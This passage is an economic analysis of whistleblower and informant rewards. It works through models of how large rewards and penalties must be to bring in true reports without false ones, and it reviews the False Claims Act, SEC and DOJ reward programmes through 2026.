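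The experiments provide much less evidence about the last column. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) point out in *Would I be Helped?* that the groups typically contained at most a handful of other bystanders, who were often the researchers' assistants, told to do nothing. To find out how often at least one person helps, they studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18).

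The footage and the experiments are compatible, because each person can be less likely to help in a crowd even though the crowd is more likely to produce a helper. If two bystanders each help with probability 0.5, independently, nobody helps in 25 per cent of cases. If sixteen each help with probability 0.23, roughly the share who did so in the footage, nobody helps in under 2 per cent. Diekmann's equilibrium is harder to reconcile with the footage, since it predicts that larger groups fail more often. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) reaches a different prediction by assuming that people dislike not knowing the odds they face. Under that assumption, the chance that someone acts may still fall with group size in small groups, but it reaches one in larger groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

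The 90.9 per cent figure is not a safe guide to reporting. Philpot and colleagues counted a calming touch or gesture as an intervention, and they counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including the opponents' friends. The cameras covered entertainment and business districts, and the comparison between small and large crowds is only a correlation. More importantly, a fight is public and over in minutes, while a witness to false accounts can put off reporting for months without anyone knowing there was something to report. The volunteer's dilemma may describe that witness better than it describes people in a street.

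### When the group punishes its own members

Witnesses who belong to a lasting group, such as a trade or a village, must also consider how a report will change their dealings with the other members. Many such groups enforce their rules by excluding offenders. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) that the threat of expulsion can sustain cooperation. That kind of model assumes everyone can see who broke the rules. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016), Ali and Miller ask what happens if the others learn of an offence only when the victim tells them.

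In the example, three members, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. Effort a costs the person who makes it a² and gives the partner a + a². If both make the effort, each gains a. If only one does, the other gains a + a², which is a² more than by making the effort. Let m be the number of future meetings a person expects with one partner, with later meetings counted for less because people care more about the present. If only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, she loses future gains worth ma. She stays honest if a² ≤ ma, so the highest effort they can sustain is m. If Carol always learned of the offence and punished Ann too, Ann would lose 2ma, and the pair could sustain effort of up to 2m.

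When m = 2, the effort is 2 without Carol's help and 4 with it. If Carol depends on Bob for news, the effort that could keep Ann honest is only about 2.57, even if Bob always tells the truth, because Ann might reach Carol first and cheat her as well. Suppose Ann has cheated Bob, the group permanently excludes offenders, and Bob then meets Carol, who has heard nothing.

If Bob tells Carol what Ann did, Ann is permanently excluded. Bob and Carol then have only each other, so they reduce their effort to 2, and Bob can expect 2 today and 4 from later meetings, for a total of 6. If he keeps quiet, Carol makes the usual effort of 2.57, and Bob can shirk and take 2.57 + 2.57² ≈ 9.2. He therefore hides what Ann did and cheats Carol. He would tell her the truth only if the usual effort were no more than 2, the level each pair can sustain on its own.

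Bob stays silent to keep Carol's trust, not to protect Ann. The fear that Ann would punish him too helped keep him honest with Carol, and once Ann is permanently excluded, that threat is gone. Carol doesn't know this unless he tells her. Ali and Miller prove that in groups of any size, no system of permanent exclusion gives members more, on average, than they could obtain if each pair enforced cooperation on its own. Members of their model can conceal past dealings but can't invent them, so lies don't cause this limit.

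Ali and Miller's remedy is to readmit offenders after a time. If Bob expects to deal with Ann again, cheating Carol puts those dealings at risk too, so he has more reason to stay honest and tell Carol what happened. Ali and Miller show that temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion if the group is large enough or its members are patient enough. In their construction, each offender returns at a separate random time. If everyone returned at once, it would offer no improvement, because Bob would no longer risk still being excluded when Ann came back.

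Permanent exclusion works again if the group keeps a public record of who met whom and when, and members can prove what happened at a meeting. Someone who won't describe a recorded meeting then looks suspicious. But if members can prove only that they met, Ann and Bob would both prefer to claim that all went well. The laboratory evidence is more about exclusion than testimony. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval found that readmitting people sooner limited retaliation, but they did not test whether victims would report.

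### Paying victims to complain

Victims have a more direct reason to speak if a complaint brings them money. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a system of private judges inspired by the Champagne fairs, where merchants from distant places traded in medieval France. In the model, no two traders meet twice, and none can see how a partner behaved before. In the example below, honest trade brings each side 1, and cheating an honest partner brings the cheater 7.

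Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade. A cheated merchant who made the enquiry may complain, at a cost, and the judge establishes the truth and awards damages. No one can force the cheater to pay, but the judge records unpaid judgments, and other merchants refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has one. Only merchants who made the enquiry can complain, which gives merchants a reason to make it.

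Milgrom and colleagues derive three conditions on the damages. The victim must receive at least enough to cover the cost of complaining. The cheater must pay at least as much as he gained by cheating, but no more than his future trade is worth, or he will refuse to pay. In the most demanding of their numerical examples, a complaint costs 3, an enquiry costs a third of the profit from honest trade, and half of whatever a cheater pays is lost in the transfer. Merchants value each trade at 90 per cent of the one before. A payment of 6 cancels the extra gain from cheating (7 − 1) and leaves the victim with 3, just enough to cover the complaint. Future trade is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6, so the cheater is just willing to pay.

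A small increase in the cost of complaining would let merchants cheat without consequence. If a complaint cost 4, the victim would need damages of 4, which would cost the cheater 8. The cheater would rather lose his future trade, worth 6, than pay, so the victim could expect nothing and would not complain.

The victim's position differs from Bob's in two ways besides the damages. The victim will never meet the cheater again, so he loses no future dealings by complaining. And a cheater who pays returns to good standing at once, whereas exclusion in Ali and Miller's model is permanent. The victim's model also assumes that the judge always finds the truth, so an honest complaint can't fail for lack of proof.

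Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts there. Victims would still need damages that covered the cost of complaining in a public court. But a court that could seize a cheater's goods could make him pay even if he didn't want to keep trading, and could award more than his future trade was worth.

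## How large a reward must be, and when it buys false reports

In the model of medieval trade, a cheated merchant complains only if the damages cover the cost of complaining. A reward must likewise cover the cost of reporting, but the enforcer pays it and can offer it to witnesses who suffered no harm. It can also attract reports from people who witnessed nothing, so a useful reward has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

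### The smallest sufficient reward

The enforcer pays R if it upholds the report, which happens with probability s when the report is true. Reporting costs the witness c either way. The participation constraint is therefore

$$sR \ge c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \ge \frac{c}{s}.$$

Suppose that a witness's time, worry and expected retaliation add up to c = 4. With s = 0.8, the smallest sufficient reward is 4/0.8 = 5, or 12.5 per cent of the fine of 40. A reward of 4 would be too small, because the witness goes unpaid one time in five. If every witness reports, the expected fine rises from 6.4 to 16 and the violation is no longer profitable. The enforcer can pay the reward out of the fine and keep 35.

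Witnesses have different costs of reporting, and the enforcer doesn't need every witness to report. Suppose 40 per cent report without pay, as in the running example, and the costs of the other 60 per cent are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Deterrence requires r = 0.625, so the reward must persuade 37.5 per cent of the reluctant witnesses. Those with the lowest costs have costs of up to 3, so a reward of 3.75 is enough. Persuading everyone would take a reward of 10. Either way, the enforcer also pays the witnesses who would have reported without a reward.

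In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2018) asks how much the US tax and securities authorities should pay whistleblowers. He finds that the smallest reward that deters a violation depends on the violator's gain, the whistleblower's personal cost and the likelihood that a report succeeds. He concludes that a less severe violation may warrant a larger reward, and that two people may warrant different rewards for the same information. In the running example, a minor violation that is hard to prove, with s = 0.5, requires a reward of 8 instead of 5. A retired employee whose cost is 1 would report the original violation for 1.25.

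### When a lie pays

Now consider someone who saw nothing. Let s₀ be the chance that the enforcer upholds a false report and c₀ its cost to the author, with s₀ = 0.1 and c₀ = 0.2. The cost is low because a liar can accuse a stranger who has no power over him, while an honest witness often has to accuse an employer. The lie pays if

$$s_0R > c_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R > \frac{0.2}{0.1} = 2.$$

An honest witness needs a reward of at least 5 to break even, but at R = 5 a liar already expects to gain 0.3. Every reward that brings in true reports therefore also makes false ones profitable.

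A reward can work alone only if c/s is no more than c₀/s₀. Protecting honest witnesses is one way to meet this condition. If protection lowers c from 4 to 1 and leaves the liar's cost unchanged, any reward from 1.25 to 2 brings in true reports without false ones. A reward could also work without protection if lying cost as much as telling the truth, because c₀ = 4 would raise the upper limit on the reward to 40.

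### Adding a penalty

Suppose the enforcer also charges L for every report it rejects. An honest witness then reports if

$$0.8R - 0.2L \ge 4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \ge 5 + 0.25L.$$

A liar stays away if

$$0.1R - 0.9L \le 0.2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \le 2 + 9L.$$

With a penalty of L = 1, the reward R can be anywhere from 5.25 to 11. The penalty raises the upper limit by much more than the lower one because the enforcer rejects nine false reports in ten but only one true report in five. At R = 8, an honest witness expects to gain 6.4 − 0.2 − 4 = 2.2, while a liar expects to lose 0.3.

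This range narrows as the enforcer gets worse at checking. If s₀ rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the upper limit falls from 11 to 7, and at s₀ = 0.192 it meets the lower limit of 5.25. The enforcer can reopen the range with a heavier penalty. In general, some reward separates true reports from false ones if

$$L \ge \frac{s_0c - sc_0}{s - s_0}$$

and s exceeds s₀. The next table gives the smallest penalty that meets this condition and the one reward that works with it.

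| Chance that a true report is upheld | Chance that a false report is upheld | Smallest penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 5.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 5.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.65 | 6.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.40 | 11.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None is enough | None |

In the fourth row, an honest witness has a 40 per cent chance of losing 7.4 on top of the usual cost of 4. A witness who breaks even on average might still refuse that gamble, and many people couldn't pay the penalty. In the last row, true and false reports earn the same amount whatever the values of R and L, and telling the truth costs more.

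### Weak claims and the cost of a lawsuit

False reports do most harm when the enforcer can't look into every report. Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction* (2014), give an example with 1,000 government contracts, each with a different supplier. A hundred of the suppliers can gain $6 million each by misrepresenting their materials, and a supplier who is found out pays $20 million. The agency has money for 50 investigations. If it picks contracts at random, each dishonest supplier has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The expected penalty is therefore $1 million, which is less than the gain, so all 100 commit the fraud.

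Suppose the agency instead receives 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones and can't tell them apart. It investigates one tip in ten, so a dishonest supplier expects to pay $2 million. (Casey and Niblett put this at $4 million, apparently because they use the share of investigations that uncover fraud, 20 per cent, as the chance of being caught.) Fraud is profitable at either figure. If the agency receives only 50 tips, a tenth as many, and all are accurate, it can investigate every one. A dishonest supplier then has a one in two chance of being caught, and the expected payment of $10 million is enough to deter the fraud.

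In Casey and Niblett's model, strong informants have proof, while weak informants have heard a rumour that is right 10 per cent of the time. Weak informants are not lying, and the model assumes that the agency easily spots outright fabrications. Reporting costs either kind of informant $250,000.

| Share of the $20 million paid to the informant | Strong informant expects | Weak informant expects | Who reports |
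|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Strong informants only |
| 25% | $5 million | $500,000 | Both |

Any share between 1.25 and 12.5 per cent keeps the weak informants out. No penalty is needed, because both kinds pay the same $250,000 to report and the weak ones have a much smaller chance of earning it back. In the running example, a reward fails without a penalty because lying costs so little.

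The same reasoning leads Casey and Niblett to favour the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what is recovered. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead pays people for tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A lawsuit costs more than a tip whatever the outcome, which raises both limits on the reward. But some costs, such as being ordered to pay the other side's legal fees, fall only on those who lose. If losing cost an extra $250,000, the upper limit would rise from 12.5 to 23.75 per cent, while the lower limit would stay at 1.25 per cent because strong informants never lose.

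A cost that falls only on losers works like L, except that a court imposes it. Casey and Niblett doubt that the SEC could fairly fine people for failed tips, since informants have no control over the investigation. If an agency could reject tips for poor quality, it would also have a reason to reject a good tip, use it anyway and keep the reward. Casey and Niblett report that plaintiffs win about 95 per cent of False Claims Act cases that the Department of Justice joins and about 5 per cent of the others. They take this as a sign that the department recognises strong cases, though its help may also explain the difference.

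They also warn that anonymity may encourage weak tips, because if informants risk nothing by reporting, any reward attracts everyone with a rumour. But an informant with proof who risks nothing also needs little reward, so an enforcer who makes reporting safer can lower the reward instead of withholding the protection.

### Changing the standard of proof

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, study deliberate lies. A firm decides whether to break the law, and an employee sees what it did and decides whether to accuse it. If the court convicts the firm, the employee receives R, and if not, he pays L. Without other costs, he reports only real violations if

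$$\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} \le \frac{L}{R} < \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With s = 0.8 and s₀ = 0.1, the penalty L must be at least a ninth of the reward R and less than four times R. Setting R = L always works if the court is right more than half the time about both guilty and innocent firms. If every accuser also suffers retaliation of P, the corresponding rule is R = L + 2P. With L = 1 and P = 4, the reward is 9, which is within the range of 5.25 to 11.

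The rule depends on liars suffering as much retaliation as honest witnesses do. With L = 0.5, the rule sets a reward of 8.5. A liar who can accuse a stranger at a cost of 0.2 would then expect to gain 0.85 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.2.

Courts may respond to paid witnesses by demanding better proof. This lowers s₀, but it also lowers s. In the next table, the penalty stays at 1 and the costs are again 4 and 0.2.

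| Standard of proof | s | s₀ | Rewards that bring in only true reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.9 | 0.3 | None |
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.25 to 11 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.03 | 9 to 39 |

A reward of 8 works only under the original standard. Under the lax standard, it also attracts liars, and under the strict standard, nobody reports. The enforcer could raise the reward to 9 under the strict standard, but even if every witness reported, the expected fine would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, officials in the US Justice Department's antitrust division opposed rewards partly because they expected courts to become stricter with paid witnesses.

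In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, a lax standard does not always lead the firm to break the law, although their introduction says it does. Even if the employee accuses the firm whatever it does, breaking the law adds (s − s₀)F to the fine that the firm expects. Under the lax standard, with a potential accuser present half the time, that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12, which still deters a violator who gains 10. The court in this model examines every accusation with the same care, however many it receives. Casey and Niblett's agency can't, so false tips do much more damage in their model.

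More accurate courts raise s and lower s₀, which widens the range between them. Greater court accuracy is the only change that Buccirossi and colleagues find always helps, and they advise against rewards in countries with imprecise courts.

### Honest witnesses who may be wrong

A penalty for rejected reports can silence people who tell the truth as they see it. A witness who expects the enforcer to uphold the report with probability p will report only if

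$$p \ge \frac{c+L}{R+L}.$$

This has the same form as Ercole's condition for hospital staff, with the penalty in place of retaliation. At R = 8 and no penalty, the witness must be at least 50 per cent sure of success. A penalty of 1 raises this to 56 per cent, and a penalty of 4 to 67 per cent. Casey and Niblett's strong informants avoid the problem only because they always win. If they won 80 per cent of the time, the extra $250,000 cost to losers would raise the smallest share that persuades them from about 1.56 to 1.88 per cent.

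A larger reward can offset the penalty, but only to a point. With L = 1, raising R from 8 to 9 brings the threshold back to 50 per cent. At the upper limit of R = 11, the threshold is still 42 per cent, so a witness with a one in three chance of success stays silent. Without the penalty, a reward of 12 would persuade that witness, but it would also give each liar an expected profit of 1.

Whether the enforcer should want this witness's report depends on how much time and money it takes to check. A report with a one in three chance of being right is worth having if an inspector can check it by digging behind a loading bay for an hour. It may not be worth having if checking it takes a million-dollar investigation and the money could have been spent on a better tip.

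The enforcer can also reserve the penalty for people shown to have lied. Buccirossi and colleagues model a second trial, held only if the first one acquits the firm, to decide whether the accuser made up the evidence. Suppose this trial convicts 80 per cent of the liars and 10 per cent of the honest accusers who come before it, and the penalty is 1.25. After a failed report, a liar expects to pay 1 and an honest witness 0.125. The upper limit on the reward stays at 11, while the lower limit falls from 5.25 to 5.03. At R = 8, an honest witness needs to be only 51 per cent sure that the report will succeed for reporting to be worthwhile.

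The objection is therefore strongest against penalties that follow automatically from rejection. A second trial doesn't remove it entirely, since a guilty firm that wins the first trial can frighten witnesses by threatening another. People may also overestimate the chance that a court will take an honest mistake for a lie.

### Why a higher cost can mean a lower reward

In *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, Givati finds that the best reward does not steadily rise or fall as the witness stands to lose more by reporting, or as the risk of false reports grows.

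The running example shows one way this can happen. With L = 1, the smallest sufficient reward is (c + 0.2)/0.8, which rises from 5.25 at c = 4 to 11 at c = 8.6. If witnesses lose more than 8.6 by reporting, any reward large enough to persuade them also makes lying profitable. An enforcer who can't raise the penalty may then do best to offer no reward.

The risk of false reports can have a similar effect. In the example where 40 per cent of witnesses report unpaid and the others' costs run from 0 to 8, a reward of 3.75 was enough for deterrence. Suppose false accusations now cost each law-abiding person 2 on average, whatever the reward. The expected fine for a violation must rise from 10 to 12 to stay 10 above the law-abiding person's cost, so the share of witnesses who report, r, must be 0.75, which takes a reward of about 5.83. If false accusations cost the law-abiding person 6, every witness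 would have to report, which takes a reward of 10, and if they cost more than 6, no reward is enough.

Givati also finds that rewarding whistleblowers is better than employing police and investigators when the risk of a false report is small. Police look for evidence themselves, so they don't depend on an accuser whom a reward might tempt to lie.

### Several people claim the reward

When several witnesses know of the same violation, the enforcer can pay only the first to report or divide the reward. Suppose each of two witnesses must decide without knowing what the other will do, and each has an even chance of being first if both report. At R = 8, a lone reporter expects to gain 2.4, but if both report, each expects to lose 0.8. If they behave alike, each reports with probability 0.75, and there is a 6 per cent chance that neither does. At R = 5, which is enough for a lone witness, neither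 reports. Both are sure to report only if the reward is at least 10.

Dividing the reward equally gives the same averages with less risk. If witnesses can find out whether somebody has already claimed, a reward of 5 is enough again, because the second witness doesn't need to report. Paying the first to report encourages speed, which helps when evidence may disappear, but a witness in a hurry may leave out documents that would have taken another week to find. If the reward is divided and informers are anonymous, someone sharing it with one other person can report under two names and receive two thirds instead of half.

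Computer scientists call this use of several false identities a Sybil attack. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Argus*, designed a reward scheme to prevent such attacks when people report pirated films, software and other digital goods. The owner hides a different code in each legitimate copy, and an informer proves they have a leaked copy by showing that they know its code. The owner uses the number of reports to judge how far a copy has spread, so an informer who reports under several names would make the leak look wider than it is. Invented leaks are not the main concern, because reports can be verified.

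If reporting under a second name costs nothing, the payments to both names must total no more than the payment for reporting under one, so that an informer can't profit by adding a name. When everyone receives the same amount, each new report must therefore cut the payment per name at least in half. An earlier scheme did this by paying each of n informers C/2ⁿ⁻¹ from a bounty of C. With a bounty of $1 million and 20 informers, each would receive about $2.

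Zhang and colleagues add a payment that favours early informers. The informer in position i out of n receives

$$B(i,n) = \frac{C}{2^{\,n-1}} - \xi_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{n}\xi_j .$$

Each informer gives up an amount ξ that depends on their position, and each earlier informer receives the same amount. For the first 20 positions in the worked example in *Argus*, ξ is a twentieth of the bounty times (i − 1)/2ⁱ⁻¹, where i is the informer's position. A $1 million bounty then produces these payments.

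| Number of reports | First informer | Second informer | Third informer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | – | – |
| 2 | $525,000 | $475,000 | – |
| 3 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $225,000 |

A lone informer who adds a second name still receives $1 million, but adding a third cuts the total to $775,000. If there are two real informers and the second adds a name, the second informer's total stays at $475,000. Waiting doesn't help either, since an earlier position always pays at least as much as a later one. The first informer keeps about $100,000 however many others follow, and the enforcer can pay guaranteed amounts soon after it confirms a report.

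But late informers get very little. With 20 informers, the fifth receives $6,250 and the tenth $196, and the scheme pays out only about a fifth of the bounty. Zhang and colleagues show that rewards must fall exponentially in any scheme that makes extra names unprofitable. They suggest hiding the number of reports so that everyone can hope to be first. Low payments to late informers are acceptable to an enforcer who needs only one report of each violation, but not to a copyright owner who wants a full count, because anyone whose cost of reporting exceeds the likely payment will not report.

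### When the reward is too large

Rewards can also change how much witnesses know. The McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. With a moderate reward, the manager shares the information and the worker usually fixes the defect. With a very large reward, the worker is more likely to report it, so the manager keeps quiet and the defect remains.

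In the running example, secrecy that lowered w from 0.5 to 0.2 would cancel the whole benefit of raising r from 0.4 to 1. The model has not been tested on data. Zheng uses Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder restricted information about its faulty devices, to show how much harm secrecy can do. The case doesn't show that rewards cause secrecy. Keeping staff uninformed makes ordinary work harder, which should limit how much most managers hide.

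Employers might also turn down a productive worker for fear that the worker will later report a violation. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models this choice, and the best reward must then account for the lost output.

A witness who learns of a violation before it happens may be able to prevent it, but then there is no violation to earn a reward for reporting. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki 2018) examines whether rewards from regulators discourage employees from raising problems inside the company. According to Iwasaki's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, employees who prevent a crime give up the reward but avoid a personal, non-financial loss, and most stop reporting internally once the reward exceeds a certain amount. Suppose this loss is 3, an internal warning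 costs 1, and reporting the crime afterwards for a reward of R brings 0.8R − 4. The employee gives the warning only if 3 − 1 ≥ 0.8R − 4, so if the reward is above 7.5, the employee does better by letting the crime happen and then reporting it. If the reward is below 5, the employee would lose by going to the authorities, so the employer has less reason to heed the warning.

A witness may also wait for a violation to grow if the reward is a share of the fine. Suppose the share is 15 per cent and the fine will rise from 40 to 60 over the next year. Reporting now brings 0.8 × 6 − 4 = 0.8, while reporting in a year brings 0.8 × 9 − 4 = 3.2. The witness waits unless there is more than a 75 per cent chance that somebody else will report first or the evidence will disappear. With a share of 25 per cent, the two amounts are 4 and 8, and this threshold falls to 50 per cent. The enforcer can remove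 the incentive to wait by paying a fixed sum or reducing the payment for late reports.

Some violators will try to outbid the reward. Buccirossi and colleagues consider an employee who reports internally to managers who are themselves guilty. With R = 8 and L = 1, the employee expects to gain 2.2 by going to the authorities, while the managers expect to lose 0.8 × 40 = 32. Any payment for silence between 2.2 and 32 leaves both better off. The reward would have to exceed 45.25 to prevent such a deal, which is more than the fine and far above the level at which false reports become profitable. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore oppose requiring employees to report internally before they can claim a reward. Where senior managers are honest, following this advice means losing some chances to stop a violation early.

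Hush money still costs the violator something. If the two sides split the difference, the payment is 17.1, and with w = 0.5 the violator expects to pay 8.55, which is more than the original expected fine of 6.4 but less than the gain of 10. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) classes blackmail as a form of private law enforcement, because the violator pays the person who discovered the violation.

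### Private enforcers paid from fines

Rewards usually supplement the work of a public enforcer, but *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), by Gary Becker and George Stigler, proposed having private people and firms do the enforcing. As Landes and Posner describe the plan, these private enforcers would investigate violations, catch violators and prosecute them. An enforcer who won a case would keep the whole fine, so R = F, and one who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs, which would serve as L.

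For centuries, English authorities paid bounties for convictions and shared fines with the people who brought offenders to court. They gradually abandoned this system in the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner argue that such payments would lead to too much enforcement, even if nobody ever accused an innocent person.

In their model, many private firms compete to catch violators, and new firms enter until fines just cover costs. Suppose that catching a share p of violators costs 50p² per violation. If the fine is F, firms collect an average of pF per violation, so they break even when pF = 50p², or p = F/50. A higher fine therefore leads them to catch a larger share of violators. A public enforcer who wanted to keep the expected fine the same would instead catch a smaller share and save money.

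| Arrangement | Fine | Share caught | Expected fine | Cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Private firms | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | 32 |
| Public enforcer | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |

Governments set fines above the harm that a violation causes because they don't catch every violator, and a high fine lets them deter violations while catching few people. Private firms respond to a high fine as they would to a high price, by producing more convictions. The government can correct this by paying the firms less than the violator loses. In the example, a reward of 10 out of a fine of 40 leads firms to catch 20 per cent of violators, the same share as the public enforcer.

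Landes and Posner compare private firms with an ideal public enforcer, but a real agency may be short of money or reluctant to act. Their argument also applies mainly to people who spend money looking for violations, and a witness who already knows of one doesn't need to search. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, suggests considering giving the fine to whoever discovers and reports the violation in cases such as antitrust and air pollution.

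Strong incentives may also fail to reduce crime. In a model from *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), crime first falls and then rises as police officers' pay depends more on results. The share of crimes that the police clear up rises with stronger incentives, so that share alone would not reveal the increase in crime.

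## What reward programmes and experiments have shown

The English system of shared fines declined in the nineteenth century, and Parliament abolished the last suits by "common informers" in 1951. A common informer was anyone who learned of a breach and sued the offender for part of the penalty. Such cases are called qui tam suits, from a Latin phrase for a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. The United States adopted the device in the False Claims Act of 1863, after contractors had sold the Union army defective supplies during the Civil War. A successful informer kept half of what the court awarded. In 1943 Congress reduced the share and barred suits based on information the government already had, and few people sued. In 1986 it increased the payments and added protection from retaliation.

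### How the American programmes pay

A company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money owes three times what the government lost, plus penalties. The whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. If a hospital overcharges Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, by $10 million, it owes at least $30 million. The whistleblower's share of that $30 million is between $4.5 million and $9 million, or up to 90 per cent of the original loss.

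Willett (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, describes the procedure for whistleblower suits. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so only the government knows of it at first. The government has 60 days, or longer if the court agrees, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may proceed alone and receives a larger share if the suit succeeds. The government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the case.

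In the fiscal year to September 2025, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion, the highest annual total in the Act's history, with over $5.3 billion from whistleblower suits. These sums come from cases filed over many years, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), so the record total doesn't reflect the record number of new suits. The total also includes money the government has not collected, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which is under appeal, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Without that verdict, the total would be about $5.2 billion.

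The SEC pays whistleblowers for tips rather than for bringing lawsuits. Anyone who volunteers original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Because the percentage applies to money collected, a tip that leads to sanctions can still earn nothing. In 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had saved its staff a great deal of time, but paid nothing because it had collected no money in the case.

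Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30 per cent of the money it collects if the award would not exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower. An award reaches that limit when the SEC collects about $16.7 million. In other cases, the SEC pays more for significant information, help with the investigation and reporting the problem inside the company first. It pays less to whistleblowers who took part in the misconduct or delayed unreasonably, and in 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay.

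Reducing the reward for late reports can discourage witnesses from waiting for a violation to grow. In the earlier example, the fine rises from 40 to 60 over a year and the witness receives 15 per cent of it. To remove the gain from waiting, the enforcer would have to cut the share for a late report to 10 per cent, so that the witness receives 6 either way.

The SEC does little to discourage weak tips. It can permanently bar someone who submits three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. But the penalty applies only to award claims, so a person who never claims an award can send any number of useless tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received that year.

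| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awards | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25,000 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | $158 million | 65 |

The tips and awards for 2026 come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) gives the number of people paid in 2024, and Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts* gives that year's total and the $600 million for 2023.

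The number of tips is a poor guide to how many witnesses come forward, because a few people can send many of them. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* excludes tips from the same two people and finds about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Excluding their tips leaves about 15,000 for 2025. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a recent surge in tips to artificial intelligence. The overall count fell slightly in 2026, though fewer tips from a few prolific senders could hide an increase among everyone else.

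The SEC's 2026 awards average about $6,100 per tip received that year, but nearly all tips earn nothing and a few earn millions. The average is also rough because investigations take years, so the SEC often pays for tips it received in earlier years. According to Legal 500, the SEC obtained $1.095 billion in monetary relief in 2026, far less than in recent years. Since awards are a share of sanctions, they may fall again later even if witnesses send equally good information.

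The Justice Department's antitrust division publicly launched a rewards programme with the US Postal Service on 8 July 2025, according to Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report*. An informant can receive up to 30 per cent of a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million. The programme formally covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service, but Arnold & Porter, in *Check Is in the Mail* (2026), expects officials to interpret this broadly. The first award, in January 2026, was $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online auctions of used cars. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the company involved had paid a fine of $3.28 million, so the informant received about 30 per cent. A department official described a "frenzy" of new reports. One award and an official's description can't show whether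 the programme has uncovered cartels that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

### The constitutional challenge

Defendants in False Claims Act cases argue that qui tam suits, which private people bring in the government's name, violate the US Constitution. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, who appoints the officers of the United States and must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants say that a private person who brings a qui tam suit exercises that power without an appointment and without enough presidential control.

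Justice Clarence Thomas voiced similar doubts in a 2023 dissent. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida became the first federal judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional, according to National Law Review's *The Battle Continues*. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court overturned her ruling on 1 September 2026, holding that whistleblowers are not officers because their role lasts for only one case. It sent the arguments about executive power and faithful execution back to the lower court, which had not considered them.

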